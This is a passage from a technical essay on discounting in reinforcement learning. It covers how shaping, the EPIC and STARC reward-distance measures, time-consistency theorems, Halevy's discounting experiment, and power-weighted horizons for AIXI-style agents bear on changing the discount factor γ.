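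The effect can be large enough to reverse a choice. Suppose an agent can move to X or Y and must then stay there forever. Each step that ends in X earns 0.5 and each step that ends in Y earns 0, so X is better at every γ. A designer working with γ = 0.9 gives X a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of 0. Moving to X now earns 9.5, and each later step there earns −0.5. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 5, the same as without shaping. At γ' = 0.99, it is −40, so the agent chooses Y.

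The designer can prevent this by recalculating the bonus with γ' in place of γ. Otherwise, the only potentials that are safe at both values are those that are equal in every state. To see why, suppose a term built for γ is also a valid shaping term at γ', with some other potential Ψ:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = γ'Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)

This has to hold for every pair of states. Varying s' alone shows that γΦ − γ'Ψ is constant, and varying s alone shows that Φ − Ψ is constant. Since γ and γ' differ, Φ must be constant. This matters because of a result by Ng and colleagues, which Gleave and colleagues restate, that if an added term does not have the shaping form, then for some reward function and some environment, none of the original best policies remains best.

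Two reward functions can be equivalent at one discount factor and not at another. For fixed states, actions and γ, Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shaping term with that γ. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies whatever the probabilities of moving between states. If those probabilities are known, other reward changes may also preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that do so in a given task.

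### How measures of reward distance treat γ

Researchers who train a program to learn a reward function from people want to know how close it is to the right one. Gleave and colleagues developed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this. EPIC first replaces each reward function R with a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

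C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

S, A and S' are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the user chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the standard versions of the two reward functions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 when ρ = −1.

EPIC's formula contains γ, but it uses the same γ for both reward functions, so it can't detect a change in γ alone. If the rewards stay the same, EPIC compares a function with itself and returns a distance of 0, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99. But an agent with γ = 0.9 would take a reward of 0.95 now over a reward of 1 one step later, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would wait.

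γ does matter to EPIC when the two reward functions differ. Suppose one is a copy of the other with a shaping term built for γ. At γ, the distance between them is 0. At γ', the standard version of the copy contains an extra (γ − γ') × (Φ(s') − average Φ), so the distance is usually positive. The guarantee that comes with EPIC also depends on γ. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that follows a best policy for the wrong reward function loses at most an amount proportional to the EPIC distance divided by 1 − γ. If everything else is equal, the limit is ten times looser at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

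Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures that also uses the probabilities of moving between states. STARC compares how two reward functions rank all policies, including bad ones, and so would pick up the reversals that the one-environment test misses. It relies on an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate about two reward functions in the same environment with the same γ. They rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

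- adding a shaping term for that γ;
- multiplying all rewards by a positive number;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

A STARC measure removes all three kinds of difference before measuring the distance. One method uses the value V(s) of any chosen policy in each state, and replaces each reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S'). Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound for their definition of loss, partly because it ignores how the environment works.

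STARC counts γ as part of the environment, along with the states, actions, transition probabilities and distribution of starting states. So, like EPIC, it returns a distance of 0 when only γ changes. That makes sense for checking a learned reward function when everyone agrees on γ, but the 0 is not evidence that two agents with different discount factors have the same objective.

### Whether time preference belongs to the objective

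Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat γ as part of what the user wants. In their example, gold nuggets of different sizes lie at different distances, and whether an agent first collects small nuggets nearby or goes for larger ones further away depends on both the rewards and γ. They propose that rewards should describe events in the environment and that a separate utility function should describe the outcome the user wants. They put γ in the utility function because it "does not originate from the MDP itself" (the Markov decision process). On this view, a new γ is a new objective even if the reward function stays the same. Their definition of an MDP still lists γ alongside the rewards, so the standard notation doesn't reliably show where γ belongs.

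Vamplew and colleagues also suggest that a program should learn the best policies for many values of γ at once and let the user pick one. The user's choice need not reflect a time preference. Someone might pick the policy for γ = 0.99 because the robot bumps into fewer walls, without caring how soon the rewards arrive.

Pitis gives a deeper argument for treating rewards and discounting together, by deriving both from an agent's preferences. The preferences are over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that they don't depend on the date or on what happened earlier, and adds seven axioms. Four of them (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) are standard in decision theory. They imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function U, which is unique up to a positive multiplier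 and an added constant. The other three concern decisions over time:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* If two policies produce the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent ranks plans the same way just before taking an action as it does just after, before it sees the result.
- *Horizon continuity.* Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets arbitrarily close in utility to following the first policy forever, as n grows.

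Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider how the agent ranks the policies Π that it could follow afterwards. Before the action it ranks them by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After the action it ranks them by the expected utility from the next state. The two rankings agree, even for random mixtures of policies, so the two utility functions can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier:

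U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s', Π)]

The constant R(s, a) is the reward, and the multiplier Γ(s, a) is the discount factor. If these preferences are the agent's objective, then the discount factor is as much a part of that objective as the reward is.

However, the result does not support a single fixed γ. The discount factor can depend on the state and action, and can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In an example from Pitis, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns values to four routes that change levels. No fixed γ fits all these values. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best policy make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their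 order.

Pitis can construct rewards that reproduce the best policy and its utility for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. The construction is the same as in Turner and colleagues' proposition, except that rewards depend on the action as well as the state. Like theirs, it can rank worse policies in the wrong order. Pitis considers this potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy. If an engineer could be sure of finding it and the environment never changed, the engineer could choose γ for convenience.

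One weakness of the derivation is that it relies partly on hypothetical preferences. An agent only ever chooses between prospects that start in its current state, but the axioms also require it to compare prospects that start in different states. Pitis defends this by imagining a designer who chooses the agent's internal state without being sure which history it corresponds to. Some people may find that too artificial to settle what an agent wants.

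As Lattimore and Hutter explain, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argue instead that an explicit discount function is unnecessary because the environment can already account for time preference by making later rewards smaller. For example, a designer can reward a parcel delivered after t steps with 0.9ᵗ and apply no discount, instead of giving it a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.9ᵗ. The agent then maximises the plain total. The approach works only if rewards shrink quickly enough for the later ones to stop mattering.

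The result of the reward test depends partly on whether discounting is kept separate or built into the rewards, even though the agent behaves the same either way. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 passes automatically if discounting is separate, but fails if it is built in, because the rewards then change. Lattimore and Hutter find Legg and Hutter's approach elegant because it allows more complex time preferences than a discount function does. They also see an advantage in keeping discounting separate, because whoever controls the agent can then directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

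Similar disagreements exist about discounting in people. Economists often treat time preference as a taste, so on this view two people who discount at different rates want different things and neither is mistaken. Some philosophers have thought it irrational to prefer a good merely because it comes sooner. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that the date of an experience is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it, and John Rawls later took a similar view. Both accepted uncertainty as a reason to discount the future.

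A person who becomes more patient has acquired a new objective if time preference is a taste, but if it is an error, they may have kept the same aim, such as a good life as a whole, and now pursue it better. Evidence about how people choose does not settle which view is right. Frederick and colleagues concluded that the discounted-utility model has little empirical support as a description of people, but Pitis replies that people often violate standards of rationality, so this does not show that discounting is irrational. To call time preference an error, we need a standard of what is good for the person apart from the discounted sum, and we cannot get one from an agent's choices alone.

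## Which discount rules keep an agent's plans the same over time

An agent following a plan ranks the remaining rewards again at every step. If the ranking changes, the agent may drop the plan even though it has learned nothing new. This never happens to an agent with a constant γ. It also never happens to some agents whose γ changes with age, so a change in γ during an agent's life need not change how it ranks plans.

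### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Suppose an experimenter asks a person three questions:

1. Today, would you choose $100 now or $105 in a week?
2. Also today, would you choose $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks?
3. Four weeks later, would you choose $100 now or $105 in a week?

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties, each of which makes two of these answers match:

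- *Stationarity* makes answers 1 and 2 match. At one moment, the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same when both move equally far into the future.
- *Time invariance* makes answers 1 and 3 match. The ranking stays the same when the moment of choice and both rewards all move by the same amount.
- *Time consistency* makes answers 2 and 3 match. Both questions concern the same payments on the same dates, so a plan that is best now is still best later if the person learns nothing new.

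Any two of these properties imply the third. For the three questions, if answer 1 matches the other two, those two match each other. The general proof applies the same reasoning to all rewards and dates. Suppose an agent's preferences are stationary and time invariant, and today it prefers x in four weeks to y in five. By stationarity, it also prefers x now to y in a week. By time invariance, it will have the same preference in four weeks, when x is immediate and y is a week away. Its later ranking of x and y therefore matches today's, as time consistency requires. The other two cases use the same steps in a different order.

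Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extend the result from single payments to streams of consumption. An agent can rank two streams in three ways: today, if they start today; today, if they start tomorrow; and tomorrow, if they start tomorrow. Each property again makes two of these three rankings agree. Stationarity concerns only today's preferences. Millner and Heal quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced it in 1960, as warning that his axioms involve "only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions.

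Researchers have often assumed time invariance. If it holds, a person is time consistent exactly when their preferences are stationary, so questions 1 and 2 are enough to detect inconsistency. If it doesn't hold, a person can be time consistent without having stationary preferences, or have stationary preferences without being time consistent.

The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* objects that ranking isolated rewards leaves out their context. Someone who likes wine occasionally, but not two days in a row, might want wine today but not in ten days if they expect to have some on day nine. Their preferences violate stationarity, although on day ten they will still agree that skipping the wine is better. They also violate time invariance, but only because the surrounding days are different. This is a reason for caution when testing people's preferences. The objection does not apply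 to agents that maximise a weighted sum of per-step rewards, because the value of one reward in the sum does not depend on the others.

### Halevy's experiment

Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia the three questions. Instead of a fixed $105, each student saw a list of later payments from $99 to $110, in steps of $1, and chose between each one and $100 a week earlier. The point where a student switched to the later payment measured their impatience. Comparing a student's three switching points showed which properties held.

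Halevy paid the students in weekly classes that they had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. A few students in each class received a payment from the $100 lists, and the others from similar lists with a tenth of the stakes. For payments in weeks four and five, a coin toss decided whether the early or the late answers counted. Of the 149 students who started, 130 also completed the second part. Halevy excluded ten who switched more than once and three who always chose the later payment, leaving 117.

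Students could have given matching answers just to avoid the risk from the coin toss. To check this, Halevy ran another experiment in which 59 students did not know that they would choose again, and only their final choices counted. The results for the $100 lists were similar:

| Properties that a student's choices satisfied | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
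| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 48 percent of students were time consistent, and about three-quarters of those were also stationary. In the second experiment, 42 percent were time consistent. These figures are based on exact matches between switching points. Allowing a difference of $1 raises the time-consistent shares to 60 and 56 percent.

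Questions 1 and 2 alone would have been a poor test of consistency. In the main experiment, they would have missed 25 of the 61 inconsistent students and wrongly flagged 15 of the 56 consistent ones.

The results also count against a popular explanation of inconsistency, that people apply the same discount weights at every moment and are especially impatient about immediate rewards. Such people would satisfy only time invariance and would demand more to wait a week now than to wait a week in a month. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 fitted this pattern. Random errors may have hidden it in some others, since a small slip in one list can move a student to the bottom row.

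Changes in circumstances may explain some of the inconsistency. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one list, and Halevy suggests that they were short of cash. Only 4 of them made time-invariant choices. A student who receives an unexpected bill may choose differently in week four without discounting differently, but those choices would still count as inconsistent.

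Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, found more evidence for this in rural Nigeria. They asked 240 people to divide vouchers between an earlier and a later date, and repeated one of the questions two months later. About 43 percent violated time consistency, but only 24 percent violated both time consistency and stationarity. People who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit and lost more wealth over the period than other participants. We therefore can't tell from either experiment how often people's discount weights themselves are inconsistent.

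### A separate list of weights for each age

For an artificial agent, we can specify the discount weights instead of inferring them from choices. Lattimore and Hutter use a model in which the weights can change with age, partly because people's do. Children plan at most a few years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

In this model, an agent of age k has a list of weights dₖ(t), one for the reward at each step t from k onwards. It ranks plans by the expected value of

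dₖ(k)rₖ + dₖ(k+1)rₖ₊₁ + dₖ(k+2)rₖ₊₂ + …

Here t is a date and not a delay. The lists for different ages can be completely unrelated. Lattimore and Hutter call the agent time consistent if every list gives the same best policies for the remaining steps in every environment. By the theorem described earlier, this holds exactly when each later list is proportional to the first:

dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every step t from k onwards

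The positive number αₖ can depend on the agent's age but not on the date of the reward.

Proportional lists are consistent because scaling all the weights leaves the order of plans unchanged.

Any other collection of lists fails in some environment. The first case is when one list gives a step zero weight and another gives it positive weight. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at that step and no reward at all, it is indifferent under the first list but prefers the reward under the second, so the sets of best policies differ.

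Now suppose all the relevant weights are positive but the lists are not proportional. There must then be two steps, t₁ and t₂, whose relative weights differ between the first list and list k:

d₁(t₂)/d₁(t₁) ≠ dₖ(t₂)/dₖ(t₁)

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, and the ratio of its discount weight for t₂ to its discount weight for t₁ is different at age 1 and age k. If r is halfway between these two ratios, the agent plans one choice at age 1 and makes the opposite choice at age k, as with two discount factors.

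Hyperbolic discounting can change an agent's plans over time. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on. At age 1, rewards at steps 2 and 3 have weights 1/2 and 1/3, so the later weight is 2/3 of the earlier one. At age 2, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio is 1/2. Now suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 7/12 (about 0.58), which is halfway between those ratios, at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3. At age 1, it values the earlier reward at 0.29 and the later one at 0.33, so it plans to wait. At age 2, it values them at 0.58 and 0.50, so it takes the earlier reward.

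The theorem covers all environments together, so an agent whose lists are not proportional may still keep its plans in a particular environment. For example, if the environment contains a single reward and the agent can only choose when to collect it, any list of falling weights makes the earliest date best.

If all the weights are positive, we can also describe a consistent agent by giving each date its own discount factor. The weight of date t is the product of the factors for all dates up to t. The factors can differ between dates, but the factor for a given date must not change as the agent gets older.

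### Why exponential discounting is the only consistent sliding rule

Under sliding discounting, the agent applies the same weights at every moment, counted from the present. If w(n) is the weight for a delay of n steps, the agent's first list is w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. One step later, the reward that had weight w(1) has weight w(0), the reward that had weight w(2) has weight w(1), and so on. By the theorem, the agent is consistent only if the new weights are all the same multiple α of the old ones:

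w(0) = αw(1), w(1) = αw(2), w(2) = αw(3), …

Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before it. If we write γ for 1/α, then w(n) = w(0)γⁿ, which is exponential discounting.

Strotz reached this result in continuous time by considering a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. The best plan makes a little extra consumption equally valuable at every date, after weighting for delay. If the person later makes a new plan for what remains, it matches the old one in general only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at every delay. In Strotz's example, exponential discounting gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 whether the person plans in 1956 or 1957, so the division of consumption between those two years planned in 1956 will still be the person's choice in 1957.

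Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule if weights depend only on delay, a condition people sometimes leave out. Strotz distinguished delay from calendar date. Someone may give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is close or because it is their birthday. The extra weight for closeness grows as the day approaches, but the extra weight for the birthday stays the same and so does not upset the person's plans.

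*Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009) challenges the usual summary with examples of hyperbolic discount functions that are consistent. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, one simple example gives step t the weight 1/(1 + t), with t always counted from the agent's start. The later *Non stationary additive utility and time consistency* proves a continuous-time version of the theorem. It requires the weighted utility of consumption to be a product of two parts, one that depends on the decision date (αₖ in Lattimore and Hutter's formula) and one that depends on the consumption date.

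The main discount rules compare as follows. Each weight is the one an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t, and κ, H, m and β are constants.

| Rule | Weight | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before step m, then 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Constant look-ahead | 1 if t − k is below H, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the present | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No | Yes | No |
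| Exponential | γᵗ⁻ᵏ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power | 1/tᵝ, with β above 1 | No | No | Yes |

A constant look-ahead makes plans inconsistent over time because the agent keeps counting new rewards as it gets older. Power weights are attached to fixed dates, so plans stay consistent, but the agent's effective horizon grows with age, which is unusual. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so using them in an endless task requires either rewards that fade or a slightly steeper formula.

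Governments face the same choice when they compare projects with distant benefits. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, contrasts US guidance, which uses a constant rate of 2 percent a year, with the UK's declining rates of 3.5 percent for delays up to 30 years, 3 percent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 percent beyond that. Suppose the UK compares a benefit of 100 in 40 years with one of 103.2 in 41 years. The extra year adds 3.2 percent, which is more than the 3 percent discount rate, so the later benefit is worth more. Twenty years from now, the delays will be 20 and 21 years and the rate will be 3.5 percent, so the earlier benefit will be worth more. This reversal would not happen if the UK tied each rate to particular calendar years instead of to the length of the delay.

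Millner and Heal show that when a group's members discount at different rates and the group adds up their discounted utilities, it can be time consistent only if it shifts influence towards its more patient members. If two members with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 start with equal influence, the less patient member's share must fall to 28 percent after 10 steps and under 1 percent after 50. If their influence stays equal, the group is time invariant but time inconsistent. Millner and Heal argue that the members' preferences do not determine whether the group should be time consistent or time invariant.

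### Switching γ with and without warning

Suppose two agents get the same per-step rewards, start at step 0 and discount at 0.99 from step 10 onwards. The first has a plain discount factor of 0.9 until a designer replaces it with 0.99 at step 10, without warning. The second has weights that contained the switch from the start. Their weights for a reward at a step t later than 10 are:

| | Weight at step 0 | Weight at step 10 |
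|---|---|---|
| Switched without warning | 0.9ᵗ | 0.99ᵗ⁻¹⁰ |
| Switch built in | 0.9¹⁰ × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹⁰ | 0.99ᵗ⁻¹⁰ |

For the agent with the built-in switch, the two weights differ by the factor 0.9¹⁰ at every t, so its lists are proportional and its plans stay the same. For the other agent, the ratio of the new weight to the old one grows by 10 percent with every step of t, so its lists are not proportional. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that this agent changes its plan in at least one environment.

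In one such environment, the earlier choice between a reward of 0.95 and a reward of 1 a step later comes at step 10. At step 0, the agent without a built-in switch plans to take the 0.95, but at step 10 it takes the 1. The agent with the built-in switch plans to take the 1 from the start.

From step 10 onwards, the two agents have the same weights. If they are in the same situation and break ties in the same way, they act alike, so no test that begins at step 10 can tell them apart. They can differ only before the switch, and only in choices that affect rewards after it. Suppose that at step 0 both can commit to either a reward of 1 at step 5 or a reward of 10 at step 60. The agent with the built-in switch values these at 0.59 and 2.1, so it chooses the later reward. The other agent values them at 0.59 and 0.02, so it chooses the earlier one. It would choose the later reward only if that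 reward were above about 329.

Neither agent is time invariant, because both become more patient over time. At any one moment, the agent without a built-in switch discounts every step by the same factor, so it is stationary but inconsistent. The agent with the built-in switch is consistent but not stationary, because before step 10 it discounts early steps more heavily than late ones. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students made choices like the first agent's and 15 made choices like the second's, although the students may have had other reasons for their choices.

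If an objective is a ranking of plans, the switch without warning changed the agent's objective, and the built-in switch did not. So to show that a change in the current value of γ has changed an agent's objective, we also need to know how the agent weighed the later rewards before the change.

Whether a switch counts as scheduled depends on the agent's weights, not the designer's intentions. If an engineer decides in advance to raise γ at step 10, but the agent's weights at step 0 are still 0.9ᵗ, the agent plans as though the rise will never happen. A built-in switch also need not depend on a date. In Pitis's derivation of discounting from preferences, the discount factor can depend on the agent's state and action, and the agent can still plan consistently because it takes later discount factors into account.

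The built-in switch is consistent because any sequence of discount factors becomes consistent if we write it into the first list, however odd the resulting preferences are. Consistency only means that the agent's later rankings agree with its earlier ones. It doesn't establish whether it is reasonable to discount heavily before step 10 and lightly afterwards.

### How much a small inconsistency can cost

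A rounding error in γ and a jump from 0.9 to 0.99 both fail the test of proportional lists. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem distinguishes them by bounding how much value an inconsistent agent can lose.

They consider an agent that follows, at each step, the policy that is best by its current list. Its regret is the value of the best policy by its first list, minus the value by that same list of what it actually does. The distance Δ between two successive lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over all the steps that remain at the later age. If rewards are between 0 and 1, then

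regret ≤ ε + Δ₁,₂ + Δ₂,₃ + … + Δₜ₋₁,ₜ

Here ε is a small allowance for the distant future, and t is the earliest step for which the rewards from t onward are worth at most ε under the first list.

The proof compares the agent's regret at successive ages. Replacing one list with the next changes the difference in value between two plans by at most Δ. By the new list, the old best plan can't beat the new one, so the regret at one age is at most the regret at the next age plus Δ. Repeating this step adds up the distances Δ until the remaining rewards are worth too little to matter.

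Suppose γ rises from 0.9 to 0.901 after the first step and stays there. If we scale the new list to start at the same weight as the old one, the distance between them is 0.09. The highest possible return is 10, so the agent loses less than 1 percent of it. A rise from 0.99 to 0.991 gives a bound of 11 percent, because the same increase in γ lengthens the effective horizon much more when γ is close to 1. For a jump from 0.9 to 0.99, the bound is larger than the highest possible return, so it isn't useful.

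The theorem also covers programs that discount exponentially but look only N steps ahead to save computation. This cut-off makes them inconsistent, because one more step comes into view each time. Successive lists differ only in the weight of that new step, so the distances add up to

γᴺ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 2.3 for N = 10, 0.05 for N = 50 and 0.0003 for N = 100. The highest possible return, measured by the program's first list, is 6.5 for N = 10 and almost 10 for the two longer look-aheads. A program that looks far enough ahead therefore loses very little, and its errors don't build up over time. Without discounting, every newly visible step has a weight of 1, so a longer look-ahead does not shrink the bound. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a constant look-ahead of two steps keeps putting off a reward and never collects it.

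In general, the bound cannot be much tighter. Lattimore and Hutter construct environments and lists of weights for which the regret comes as close to the bound as we like. But those lists change drastically at every step, so most agents with small drifts in γ probably have less regret than the bound allows.

The timing of a change in γ also limits the regret. Under the original weights of an agent with γ = 0.9, rewards from step 10 onwards carry 35 percent of the total weight, and rewards from step 50 onwards carry about 0.5 percent. If a designer changes γ without warning at step 50, the agent can lose at most about 0.5 percent of the highest possible return under those weights, whatever it does afterwards. The loss can be very different under the new weights. Suppose the agent takes a reward of 1 at step 5 and gives up a reward of 10 at step 60. This is the best choice under its original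 weights, but if γ changes to 0.99 at step 10, the agent would then prefer to have the 10 still to come.

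## Universal agents whose planning horizon grows with age

Power weights, which weight the reward at step t by 1/tᵝ, keep an agent's plans consistent while its horizon grows with age. Marcus Hutter recommends such weights for learning agents in general, and they address a problem with AIXI, his idealised agent for unknown environments.

### AIXI and its horizon

AIXI plans over every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment ν a starting weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces ν, so simple environments count for more. After each observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical model of a powerful goal-directed agent. *Self-Optimizing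 and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that no other policy does at least as well as such an agent in every environment it considers and better in at least one.

AIXI's designer must choose a horizon because the sum of rewards has to end at some step or give later rewards less weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives an example of how this choice can go wrong. At each step, an agent can wait or act. The first time it acts, at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and it receives no other reward.

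With a fixed lifetime of m steps, the agent waits until step m. This works well if m is large, but engineers often don't know m, because how long they run a program may depend on how well it does. If they let m grow without limit, the best plan is to wait forever, which yields no reward. An agent with a constant look-ahead of two steps also waits forever, because acting one step later always yields more reward. Making the look-ahead grow with age does not by itself solve this. Hutter warns that an agent that plans up to step k² at step k can perform very poorly, and in this example it also never acts.

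An agent with a fixed γ does better. At γ = 0.9, it acts at step 4 and receives 0.75. At γ = 0.99, acting at step 10 or step 11 is equally good, and the reward is about 0.9. But the agent's effective horizon never grows, and a horizon of five steps, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. If an engineer keeps raising γ to fix this, the agent's plans become inconsistent, unless its discount weights include these increases from the start.

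### How power weights stretch the horizon

Power weights contain such a schedule of rises. At step t, the weight still to come is approximately t^(1−β)/(β − 1), for β above 1. The number of steps h that hold half of it satisfies

(t + h)^(1−β) = ½ t^(1−β)

Solving for h gives

h = t(2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)

With β = 2, h equals t. An agent at step 100 has half of its remaining weight in the next 100 steps, and an agent at step 1,000 has half in the next 1,000. Hutter finds this growth appealing partly because people of age k rarely seem to plan more than k years ahead. Other rules give very different spans:

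| Weight of the reward at step t | Steps holding half the remaining weight, at step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step 2,000, then 0 | 950 | 500 |
| 0.99ᵗ | 69 | 69 |
| 1/t³ | 41 | 414 |
| 1/t² | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

With β = 2, the ratio between the next step's weight and the current one is (t/(t + 1))². It rises from about 0.98 at step 100 to 0.998 at step 1,000, so an observer would see the agent become more patient. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after 50 steps. At step 100, the later reward is worth 2 × (100/150)² = 0.89, so the agent takes the immediate reward. At step 1,000, the later reward is worth 2 × (1,000/1,050)² = 1.81, so the agent waits.

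But the agent's ranking of plans has not changed. The weights for steps 1,000 and 1,050 are 1/1,000² and 1/1,050² at every age, so the agent was already planning at step 100 to wait at step 1,000. Its lists of weights at different ages are proportional, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for consistency.

If a designer raises an agent's γ from 0.98 to 0.998 without warning, the agent makes the same two choices, but at step 100 it plans to take the 1 both times.

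Power weights make the objective depend on when the agent's clock started. If an engineer resets the clock to 1 at step 1,000, a reward 50 steps away falls from 91 percent of the weight of an immediate one to 0.04 percent. The agent now takes the immediate reward of 1, so the reset has changed its ranking of plans. Resetting an exponential discounter's clock multiplies all its weights by the same number, so its ranking stays the same.

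The length of a time step doesn't matter for power weights. Halving it doubles every t, which divides all the weights by the same factor, 2ᵝ. Hutter considers it an advantage that these weights need no fixed time scale such as m or 1/(1 − γ). The designer must still choose β, which sets how far the agent looks ahead relative to its age.

### Why a longer horizon keeps an agent exploring

Exploration usually costs something now and pays off later, so a fixed horizon limits how much of it is worthwhile. Suppose a safe slot machine pays 0.5 at every step. A risky machine pays 1 every time with probability p and otherwise never pays, and one try reveals which. Trying it costs 0.5 if the machine is bad and gains 0.5 at every step if it is good. With exponential discounting, a try is worthwhile when

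p/(1 − γ) > 1 − p

At γ = 0.9, the agent tries the risky machine only if p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If p is 1 percent, the agent never tries it, however long it lives.

Weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) are close to 1/t² and easier to add up. The weights from step t onwards sum to exactly 1/t, which is t + 1 times the weight of step t alone. Because this ratio grows with t, a 1 percent chance of a better machine eventually becomes worth testing. The best time to test is around step 196, because waiting makes the possible loss less important. The agent plans this from the start.

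Lattimore and Hutter note that in problems with several such machines and random payouts, a Bayesian agent with a fixed γ can have losses that grow in proportion to time. Other algorithms have losses that grow only logarithmically. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent with a growing horizon also loses less and less per step.

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if the value of its future rewards converges to what an agent that knew the environment in advance could get. His main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising for a given set of environments, then so is the Bayesian policy that averages over that set. The proof starts from the fact that the Bayesian policy has the highest average value. Suppose another policy falls short of the best value in environment ν by Δ_ν, and let w_ν be the agent's current weight for ν. The Bayesian policy's average shortfall can't be larger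 than Σ w_ν Δ_ν, and its shortfall in the true environment μ is one part of that average. So

shortfall in μ ≤ (Σ w_ν Δ_ν)/w_μ

If the other policy's shortfalls all shrink to zero and w_μ does not, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. Hutter shows that, with probability 1, w_μ does not shrink to zero.

Hutter proves that a self-optimising policy exists for the set of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy keeps returning to every state. The policy he constructs acts at random for a while to estimate the environment, then follows the best policy for that estimate. This works only if the random phase's share of the remaining weight shrinks to zero as the agent ages. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), ten steps take up 9 percent of the remaining weight at step 100 and 1 percent at step 1,000. With γ = 0.9, they take up 65 percent at every age.

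The formal condition is that the ratio between successive weights approaches 1. The weights 1/t² satisfy it, but γᵗ does not for any γ below 1. The difference may be small in practice, since ten steps carry only 0.01 percent of the total weight at γ = 0.99999. The theorem also doesn't cover environments with irreversible mistakes. Hutter gives losing an arm as a reason why the real world isn't ergodic.

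### Discounted value and average reward

A designer who maximises the long-run average reward doesn't have to choose discount weights. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* compares the average reward up to step m, as m grows, with the discounted average of all rewards from step k onwards, as k grows. If both averages converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

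The long-run average reward can converge even when the discounted average does not. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a long-run average of 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 their discounted average alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. If the runs get longer, with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the long-run average is still 1/2, but the discounted average swings between almost 0 and almost 1 because each run eventually lasts longer than the agent's horizon. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the discounted average of this sequence converges to 1/2.

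Roughly, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted reward has a limit whenever the average reward does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward has a limit whenever the discounted reward does. Power weights satisfy both conditions, so in the long run an agent that uses them values a stream of rewards at its average whenever that average exists, although early rewards count heavily when the agent is young.

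### When no agent can learn to act optimally

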